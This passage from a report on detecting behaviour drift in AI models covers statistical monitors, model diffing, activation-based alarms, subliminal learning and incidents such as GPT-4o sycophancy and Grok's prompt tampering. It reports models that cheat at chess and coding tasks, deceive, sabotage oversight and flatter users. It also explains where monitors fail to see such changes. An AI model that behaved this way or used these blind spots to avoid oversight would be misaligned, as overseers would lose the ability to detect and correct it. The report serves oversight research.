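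The problem is even worse if the monitor has to estimate a normal trend as well as a normal level. Yakir and colleagues note that a slope present from the beginning then looks exactly like no change. A developer who expects a behaviour rate to rise slowly, and estimates that rise from the first few versions, could therefore count unwanted drift as normal. The developer would need versions from before the drift, or a separate decision about what trend is acceptable, to distinguish the drift from the expected rise.

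### When the monitor measures only part of the change

In the formulas, s is the slope of the *measured* rate, so it depends on the scorer. With the scorer that flags 90% of answers that have the behaviour and 5% of those that don't, and with no version noise, latency in the running example rises from 5.0 to 6.1 cycles.

With the scorer that catches one case in five, latency rises only to about 8.8 cycles, because lower sampling noise partly offsets the smaller measured slope. By then the true rate has risen by 1.8 points, but the measured rate has risen by 0.35. Estimating the size of the true change from the measured rate would require the scorer's error rates.

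If the test prompts never draw out the behaviour, or nobody scores it, the measured slope is zero and the evidence stays at zero on average, however fast the true rate is rising. Scoring more answers does not help.

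## Changes in narrow topics and in behaviours nobody is testing

A behaviour rate is an average over many prompts, so it may barely move when a model changes a great deal on one topic. Suppose an update raises the rate in the running example from 10% to 30%, but only on questions about tax, which make up 1% of the test prompts. The overall rate rises by 1% of 20 points, or 0.2 points. That rise is the same size as one cycle of drift, and detecting it takes about 356,000 answers per version.

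Waiting for the change to grow may not help. Even if the model showed the behaviour in every answer about tax, the overall rate would rise by only 0.9 points. A comparison with 5,000 answers per version can reliably detect an increase of 1.7 points, so it would probably miss even that increase.

### Testing one topic or a thousand

If the monitor already suspects tax questions, the usual sample-size formula gives

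n = 2.80² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 59

About 60 answers on tax from each version are therefore enough.

Usually the monitor doesn't know in advance which topics may have changed. Sorting the prompts into 1,000 topics and testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms for an unchanged model. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm probability by the number of tests, so each topic is tested at the 0.005% level. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the results for related topics are correlated.

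The stricter level raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. Adding 0.84 for 80% sensitivity brings the total to 4.90, and the formula now gives about 180 answers per topic, or 180,000 per version.

| Topics tested | Answers per topic | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 140 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 180,000 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 2.2 million |

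Monitoring ten times as many topics requires only about 40 more answers per topic, because extreme results become rare very quickly as the alarm line moves out. The normal approximation is rough at 4 standard errors, so an exact test is safer. The total is large mainly because every topic needs its own answers. The 5,000 answers in the running example would cover about 40 topics.

Still, 180,000 answers is only half the number needed to detect the same change in the overall rate. The gap is much wider for smaller topics. With 1,000 topics, the average one makes up 0.1% of prompts, so a 20-point change in that topic moves the overall rate by 0.02 points. Detecting that would take about 35 million answers.

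Screening the topics first saves more answers. The monitor can test every topic at the uncorrected 5% level, then collect new answers on the 50 or so topics flagged and apply the correction only to those. With a sensitivity of 90% at each stage, the combined sensitivity is still about 80%, and the total falls to roughly 87,000 answers. The second test needs new answers because the first selected topics whose answers happened to look extreme.

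### Many narrow tests or a few broad ones

False alarms increase with the number of behaviours in the same way. If a monitor watches 20 behaviours, each with an average run length of 100 cycles, and their false alarms are independent, a false alarm will occur about every five and a half cycles. At Cursor's pace, that is nearly every day. For the whole monitor to average 100 cycles between false alarms, each behaviour needs an average run length of about 2,000 cycles.

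For a steady drift, this adds little delay. Suppose the behaviour becomes more common on tax questions by 2 points per cycle, which raises the overall rate by 0.02 points. With sampling noise alone, the earlier formula gives a latency of 23 cycles for the overall rate, by which time the rate on tax questions has risen by 46 points. A monitor who scores 180 tax answers in every cycle would detect the drift in about 3.3 cycles. Watching 1,000 topics requires an average run length of 100,000 for each, but the latency rises only to 4.4 cycles because it depends on the cube root of ln A. The main burden is scoring 180,000 answers per version instead of 5,000.

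Narrow tests are bad at detecting a small change that affects every topic. If the rate rises by 0.3 points on all 1,000 topics, 180 answers on any one topic will not reveal the change, but the pooled 180,000 answers usually will. The monitor can run both kinds of test on the same answers. Splitting the 5% false-alarm allowance equally between the pooled test and the topic tests raises the number of answers needed per topic from 180 to about 190.

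The topics used to sort prompts also have to match the change. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a model came to answer in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a female name and on none that contained a male one. Sorting prompts by subject would scatter the affected ones across every topic. If 1% of the prompts contained a female name, only about 0.24% of all answers would be in French.

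Anyone who recorded the language of each answer could easily detect this change, because the behaviour almost never occurs otherwise. Among 5,000 prompts, 50 would contain a female name and about 12 would get a French reply. But someone who scores only flattery and harmful advice would have no reason to count the French replies.

### Finding behaviours that are not on the list

A monitor can find changes that nobody thought to test for by having a language model compare the answers of two versions and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and the method then grouped similar differences and summarised each group in a sentence. A second model checked these summaries on 500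 new prompts.

They applied this to the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The method showed that the preview used tables more often, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of answers from the stable version and 13.9% from the preview. The share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A simple test with 1,000 prompts per version can detect changes this large once somebody knows to count tables or equations.

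A plausible description of how a model changed may still be wrong, so it needs a statistical test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group the prompts by subject and have a language model write one hypothesis per group on how the two versions differ, based on about 20 pairs of answers. Another model sees the hypothesis and an answer to a new prompt, but not which version wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each version. If the scores separate the two versions better than chance, the hypothesis has some support.

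The method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m

It accepts the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, to q. With 135 hypotheses and q at 5%, a lone finding needs a p-value of at most 0.00037, the same as under Bonferroni. If 108 hypotheses pass, the limit for each is 0.04. A monitor who can investigate many findings and tolerate a few false ones may prefer this procedure because it misses fewer real changes than Bonferroni.

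Pope and colleagues first tested the method by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. For every persona, each of the four runs produced at least one validated hypothesis that described the persona correctly. But an instruction in every prompt is a strong and widespread change, so this test provides little evidence of how well the method detects small changes.

Their tests on altered models are more informative. After ten facts were edited in a Llama model, the method validated 41 of 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus and the USSR when they were irrelevant, and some of the edits had concerned that region. A conventional yes-or-no test on the same subjects showed almost no change. The method was also applied to a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. It validated none of the 135 hypotheses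 about personality, but about 10 of 50 on prompts about people and other named subjects, where the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate. Each hypothesis cost about $0.09, so a full comparison with 200 hypotheses costs about $18.

Without such tests, automated auditors make many false discoveries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of auditor to search a single model for patterns, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The auditors decided for themselves what counted as a discovery, and their false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%.

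The researchers then had each auditor use half of its queries to search and the other half to test what it had found. They used a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, which measure evidence in the same way as the wealth in Richter and colleagues' audit. With the false discovery rate limited to 10% and 1,000 hypotheses, a single discovery needs a wealth of 10,000, while ten discoveries need 1,000 each. This limit holds however the hypotheses depend on each other, unlike the usual guarantee for p-values. The false discovery rate fell to around 10%, but the auditors made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. DISCO, another method in the paper, recovers some of the loss by correcting for the number of hypotheses it actually tests instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

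Kempf and colleagues also examined a model trained to assume its user was female. Their method and a rival both missed this assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers, and few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. Both methods reported other real changes instead, including shorter and less detailed answers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found the same problem in comparisons of how well models predict text, where average scores often conceal differences on particular kinds of text.

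### Tracking traits during training

A developer can also look for drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in these activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as flattery or malice. To find one, researchers have the model answer questions while displaying the trait and then while avoiding it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vector as the difference between the average activations of the two groups of answers. The developer can then measure how far later versions have moved in that direction.

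Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed this into an alarm. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations just before it began to answer. For each trait they calculated

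shift = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · d

where d is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, the measurement contains no noise from sampling answers.

The researchers used some of the fine-tuning runs to learn which combinations of shifts predicted misconduct. They called a checkpoint dangerous if a separate model judged more than 6% of its scored answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the alarm missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it went off no later than the checkpoint where the share of misaligned answers rose above 6%.

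Such an alarm could stop a version before release, while a test across versions needs at least one finished version and usually several. But a 2% false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs 13 times per training run. If the false alarms were independent, about 23% of harmless runs would have at least one. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using the alarm to decide when to run more demanding tests on the answers, which makes false alarms less of a problem.

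Harmless training also moves the activations. Two Llama checkpoints had shifted equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full pattern across seven traits distinguished them. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the shift levelled off within ten steps and no longer indicated how far the misconduct had progressed. They warn that a new architecture, training method or starting model may require recalibration, which would be a serious drawback over a long series of cycles.

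*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that 24 versions of a Qwen model, each trained for a different trait, all moved partly in the same direction. This common shift made up about half the length of each version's total shift. Much of what a monitor detects in the activations may therefore show only that the developer has trained the model, which is already known.

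It is also uncertain how long a persona vector stays valid. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits were informative across checkpoints and later stages of training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which maps how models respond to many such vectors, leaves open whether its map would still hold after fine-tuning. A developer can extract the vectors again from each version, but then the vectors used to measure the model change along with it.

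### Comparing the internals of two versions

Persona vectors require a list of traits. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by splitting activations into many features, many of which match a recognisable concept. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used one with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. One feature that stood out responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activation made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open models.

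The toxic persona feature can become more active before a test of the model's answers detects misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

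These results show an earlier warning than a test with 44 prompts gives, but a larger or better-targeted set of prompts might have caught the change in the answers sooner. Wang and colleagues also knew what kind of misconduct to look for. When they repeated the ranking without the misconduct prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone reading through those 100 might have noticed them. But they did not establish whether the rest of the method would work for an unknown behaviour, and they note that they studied a brief, narrow round of fine-tuning.

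Narrow training may be unusually easy to recognise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals, using only the first five tokens of random web texts. The average difference in activations, translated back into words, often revealed the subject of the training. An automated investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. An ordinary training cycle combines many kinds of data, so its traces could be much fainter.

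If the developer replaces the base model, features from the old version may not carry over. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by learning one set of features for two different models from 100 million pairs of activations. All of these methods need the model's weights, so a regulator with only API access cannot use them.

### What training data can hide

Inspecting the training data could in principle reveal a problem before the new version exists. A reviewer may find incorrect medical advice or, as at OpenAI, a reward that favours goblins. But a model can also acquire a behaviour from data that have no visible connection to that behaviour.

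Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite, despite never receiving the instruction. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls and the student was a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits also passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

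When a developer trains a new version on the previous version's answers, the two versions usually share a base model, so the answers may pass on a tendency that someone reading them would miss. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary auditing of the data would not catch the signal.

Later experiments extended the effect beyond favourite animals. The model that answered female names in French had learned to do so from number sequences containing neither names nor French. Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on number sequences from the original model, or from copies whose activations the researchers had shifted in random directions, tried to cheat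 in at most 7.3% of games.

Other work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. The student models in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, so the two papers' results are compatible. How much subliminal learning matters in practice therefore depends partly on how the developer trains each version.

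Nief and colleagues also found that a student often showed the trait only under the system prompt it had during training. One model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt it had during training and 12.9% of the time with none. A monitor who tested only without a system prompt would have missed most of the change.

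Schrodi and colleagues earlier traced the transfer to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. Hadley and Gultepe found that the weight changes the data would cause during training reflect the teacher's trait, which might allow auditors to check data without relying on reading the text.

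The activations may be easier to interpret than the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's activations carried nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified traits from the student's LoRA weights, without access to the training data. The automated investigator in the 2025 study of activation differences also correctly reported a strong preference for cats in a model that had acquired it from number sequences.

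## How long recorded changes took to notice

Most of the behaviour changes AI companies have publicly explained were jumps, and user complaints were usually the first sign. The table lists eight jumps and one slower change. The dates come from the companies' own accounts: two posts by OpenAI, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and statements from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

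| Change | Published size | Start | First signal | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users more | None | 24 April 2025 | User feedback, internal signals | 3 days to a first fix, 4 to the rollback |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | None | 14 May 2025 | Users' posts | A few hours |
| Grok posts antisemitic replies | None | 7 July 2025 | Replies seen the next morning | 16 hours |
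| Claude requests reach the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 5 August 2025 | User reports | 30 days |
| Claude inserts stray characters | None | 25 August 2025 | User reports | 8 days |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | Setting lowered from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | User reports | 34 days |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | Every turn, in sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March 2026 | User reports | 15 days |
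| Claude Code gets an instruction to be brief | 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 April 2026 | A broader evaluation | 4 days |
| OpenAI's models mention goblins more | "Goblin" up 175% after one release | By November 2025 | User complaints, one researcher | About 4 months |

Only the flattery and the goblins came from training. The companies say that in the other cases the weights stayed the same while the instructions, settings or servers around them changed. Those cases are evidence of how quickly people notice a change, but not of how models drift across training cycles.

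### An update that passed its tests

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its usual checks, including fixed test sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test, which compares ratings and usage from a small group given the new version with those of other users. Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said it felt "slightly off", but their instructions did not mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and none of the launch checks tested for it. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the staff's doubts.

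The A/B test was badly suited to catching this change because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included a new reward based on the same kind of ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training could make the model more flattering and the test would record an improvement. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, the company added that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone but may have caused the problem in combination.

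OpenAI could have detected the change before launch by comparing how often the new and previous versions flattered users on a fixed set of prompts. It has not published how large the change was, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 680 answers per version, and a change that became obvious over one weekend was probably at least that large. Kempf and colleagues used a language model to describe how versions of Gemini differed, and their method might have found the change without a flattery test. But OpenAI might have launched even with a better test, since it went ahead despite a warning from its own staff. It has since said it will block launches over personality and behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good.

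The rollback returned users to the previous version, but earlier updates could already have made that version more flattering, so it may not have been a neutral baseline. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### Faults that affected only some users

Anthropic's faults of August 2025 took longer to find because each affected only part of the traffic. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this far more common, and the worst hour came two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

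Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two more faults made the reports harder to interpret. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could make the software drop the most likely token, but only under certain conditions, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

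The first fault was hard to detect in early August because so few requests went to the wrong servers. Suppose answers fail 10% of the time on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises by 0.32 percentage points, and detecting that rise would take about 140,000 answers from each period. When 16% do, the rate rises by 6.4 points, and detecting that would take about 430 answers from each period. But a monitor who recorded which type of server handled each request, and compared similar requests across the two types, would need only about 20 answers from each type, even in early August.

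The hourly tests for any change would also have had trouble detecting this fault. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to a wrong server, at least one request in a set of fifteen would be misrouted in only about 11% of hours, and usually only one. Tests on a separate, correctly configured copy would never have encountered the fault. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

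In spring 2026, three overlapping changes to Claude Code caused similar confusion. In the first, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. It announced this inside the product, but most users kept the new default and some complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The second was a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce.

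The third change told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines of the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Small evaluations easily miss a difference of that size. If a pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, an unpaired comparison needs about 3,800 independent tasks per version to detect the drop 80% of the time.

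Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public, which would make it easier for them to notice faults like the second one.

### Grok's instructions

A new system prompt takes effect without training, and two of the Grok incidents of 2025 were brief and conspicuous. According to xAI, somebody changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. A New York Times reporter documented the replies the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses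 Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Less than two months later, an update restored old instructions for Grok, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Engadget quotes xAI's explanation that these instructions led Grok to reinforce users' hate speech. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live.

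Software can catch an unauthorised prompt without statistics by comparing the text that reaches the model with the last approved text and raising an alarm if they differ. It has to check the complete text, because the July instructions came from another part of the code. This check would not flag a prompt the company had approved, so each approved change also needs a test of the model's answers.

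### Grok's political answers over time

The New York Times tried to measure how xAI's prompt changes had affected Grok's politics. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published or used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This method isolates the effect of the prompts, so it doesn't measure any effect of retraining.

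Under the 11 July prompt, more than half of Grok's answers were further right than before. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, that would be weak evidence of an overall shift, because moves in random directions would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. But some individual answers changed clearly. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and in July it said that data suggested the left had been.

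Users noticed this too, and by 8 July Fortune (2025) was reporting complaints that Grok had moved to the right. One expert attributed the shift to a new instruction to assume that some media information was biased. xAI temporarily withdrew one of the instructions and restored an earlier prompt on 15 July, so the changes were not a steady drift.

Later measurements used different questions, so they don't form a series. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, 40% of Grok's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, 33% gave only right-leaning ones and 27% gave both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the version as Grok 4.3. In October, IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* described a study that required Grok 4.7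 to name one candidate in each race. The first test allowed balanced answers and the second did not, so the difference in results doesn't establish that Grok moved sharply to the right in those four months. The October results also came from the API, and most users would have seen something different because the consumer version of Grok at first declined to recommend a candidate.

Blaze Media's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reports that a pseudonymous engineer ran the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, an online test, at least five times on each of several models, including three versions of Grok. Of the three, Grok 4.3 was furthest right, followed by 4.5 and then 4.6. Even if the measurements are accurate, this is weak evidence of a trend, because three versions that differed only by independent random variation would line up in one direction or the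 other a third of the time.

### Changed answers or lost ability?

An early study of ChatGPT shows how a real change can be misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

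These differences were much larger than the models' ordinary inconsistency. Kaplan notes that when the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. But the tests were run on only two dates, so they could not distinguish a sudden change from gradual drift.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected to the interpretation of an early version of the study, which had tested the models only on prime numbers. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the model had changed its guess without losing any ability, because it had never properly checked the numbers. The study also counted code as a failure if extra text in the answer prevented it from running directly, without testing whether the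 code itself was correct.

The study's later figures, which cover both primes and composites, don't settle the dispute. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on an even mix of the two, well below the reported 84%. The critics had left out composites with factors below 30, so their questions may have been harder. A monitor who recorded how often each version answered "prime", separately for primes and composites, could tell a change in guessing from a change in accuracy. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

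The researchers could compare the two versions directly because OpenAI still offered both, which isn't always the case. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that the provider could redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

### A drift that people noticed early

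The increase in goblin mentions is the only change in the table that fits the definition of drift, and even it came in sizeable steps. OpenAI first saw it clearly after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, though it may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. The company found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and those of "gremlin" by 52%.

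The increase in goblin mentions did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI did not find the connection to the Nerdy personality until a larger increase appeared with GPT-5.4. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had the Nerdy option but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

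Word counts require no automatic scorer, so a monitor could compare them at every release. OpenAI does not say how common the word was at first. If one answer in 10,000 contained it, detecting a 175% increase would take about 96,000 answers per version. Watching 50,000 words with a Bonferroni correction would raise that to about 400,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could easily collect that many. The monitor would also detect many harmless changes in vocabulary, so someone would still have to decide which changes to investigate.

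The delay here came mainly from deciding what to investigate. OpenAI had measured the increase by November but did not find the cause until months later. A CUSUM would have carried that evidence forward to the next release, but it could not have shown that the apparently harmless habit came from a faulty reward.

### What companies say they compare

The companies describe their usual checks mostly as tests of a new version before release. Anthropic uses benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then releases changes to a small group first. A spokesman told the Washington Post that Anthropic also tests extensively for political bias before every model launch. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o incident that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would describe known limitations even for small updates.

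In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that fewer than 0.01% of responses in live traffic showed detectable political bias, and that the share was declining with newer models. In The Washington Post's later test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The two figures cover different models and use different definitions, and the rate also depends on which questions are asked. If one conversation in a thousand were about politics, a bias rate of 10% in those conversations would appear as 0.01% of all traffic. Detecting a doubling of that overall rate would take about 235,000 answers per version.

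None of these statements describes comparing each release with a fixed older version or adding up evidence across releases. The companies may do both internally, and OpenAI's claim of a declining bias rate implies some record of earlier versions. But the published descriptions are not detailed enough to tell how small a drift the checks would detect.

### Deliberate changes in small steps

None of these cases is a documented example of a developer deliberately changing a behaviour little by little over many training cycles. Grok came closest, because xAI adjusted its political answers several times in 2025, but did so by editing prompts.

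Other changes have no confirmed cause. In April 2025, Grok no longer named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another hidden control, but version noise could also produce such a change. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found on commercial endpoints are also hard to explain, as are the shifts between generations in Fan and colleagues' audit of open models.

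The lack of a confirmed case of gradual steering among these incidents doesn't show that it is rare. Obvious failures are more likely to become public, because users complain and companies then have a reason to explain what happened. A rise of 0.2 points per cycle might attract no complaints, and even if an outsider measured it, only the developer's internal records could confirm that it was intentional.
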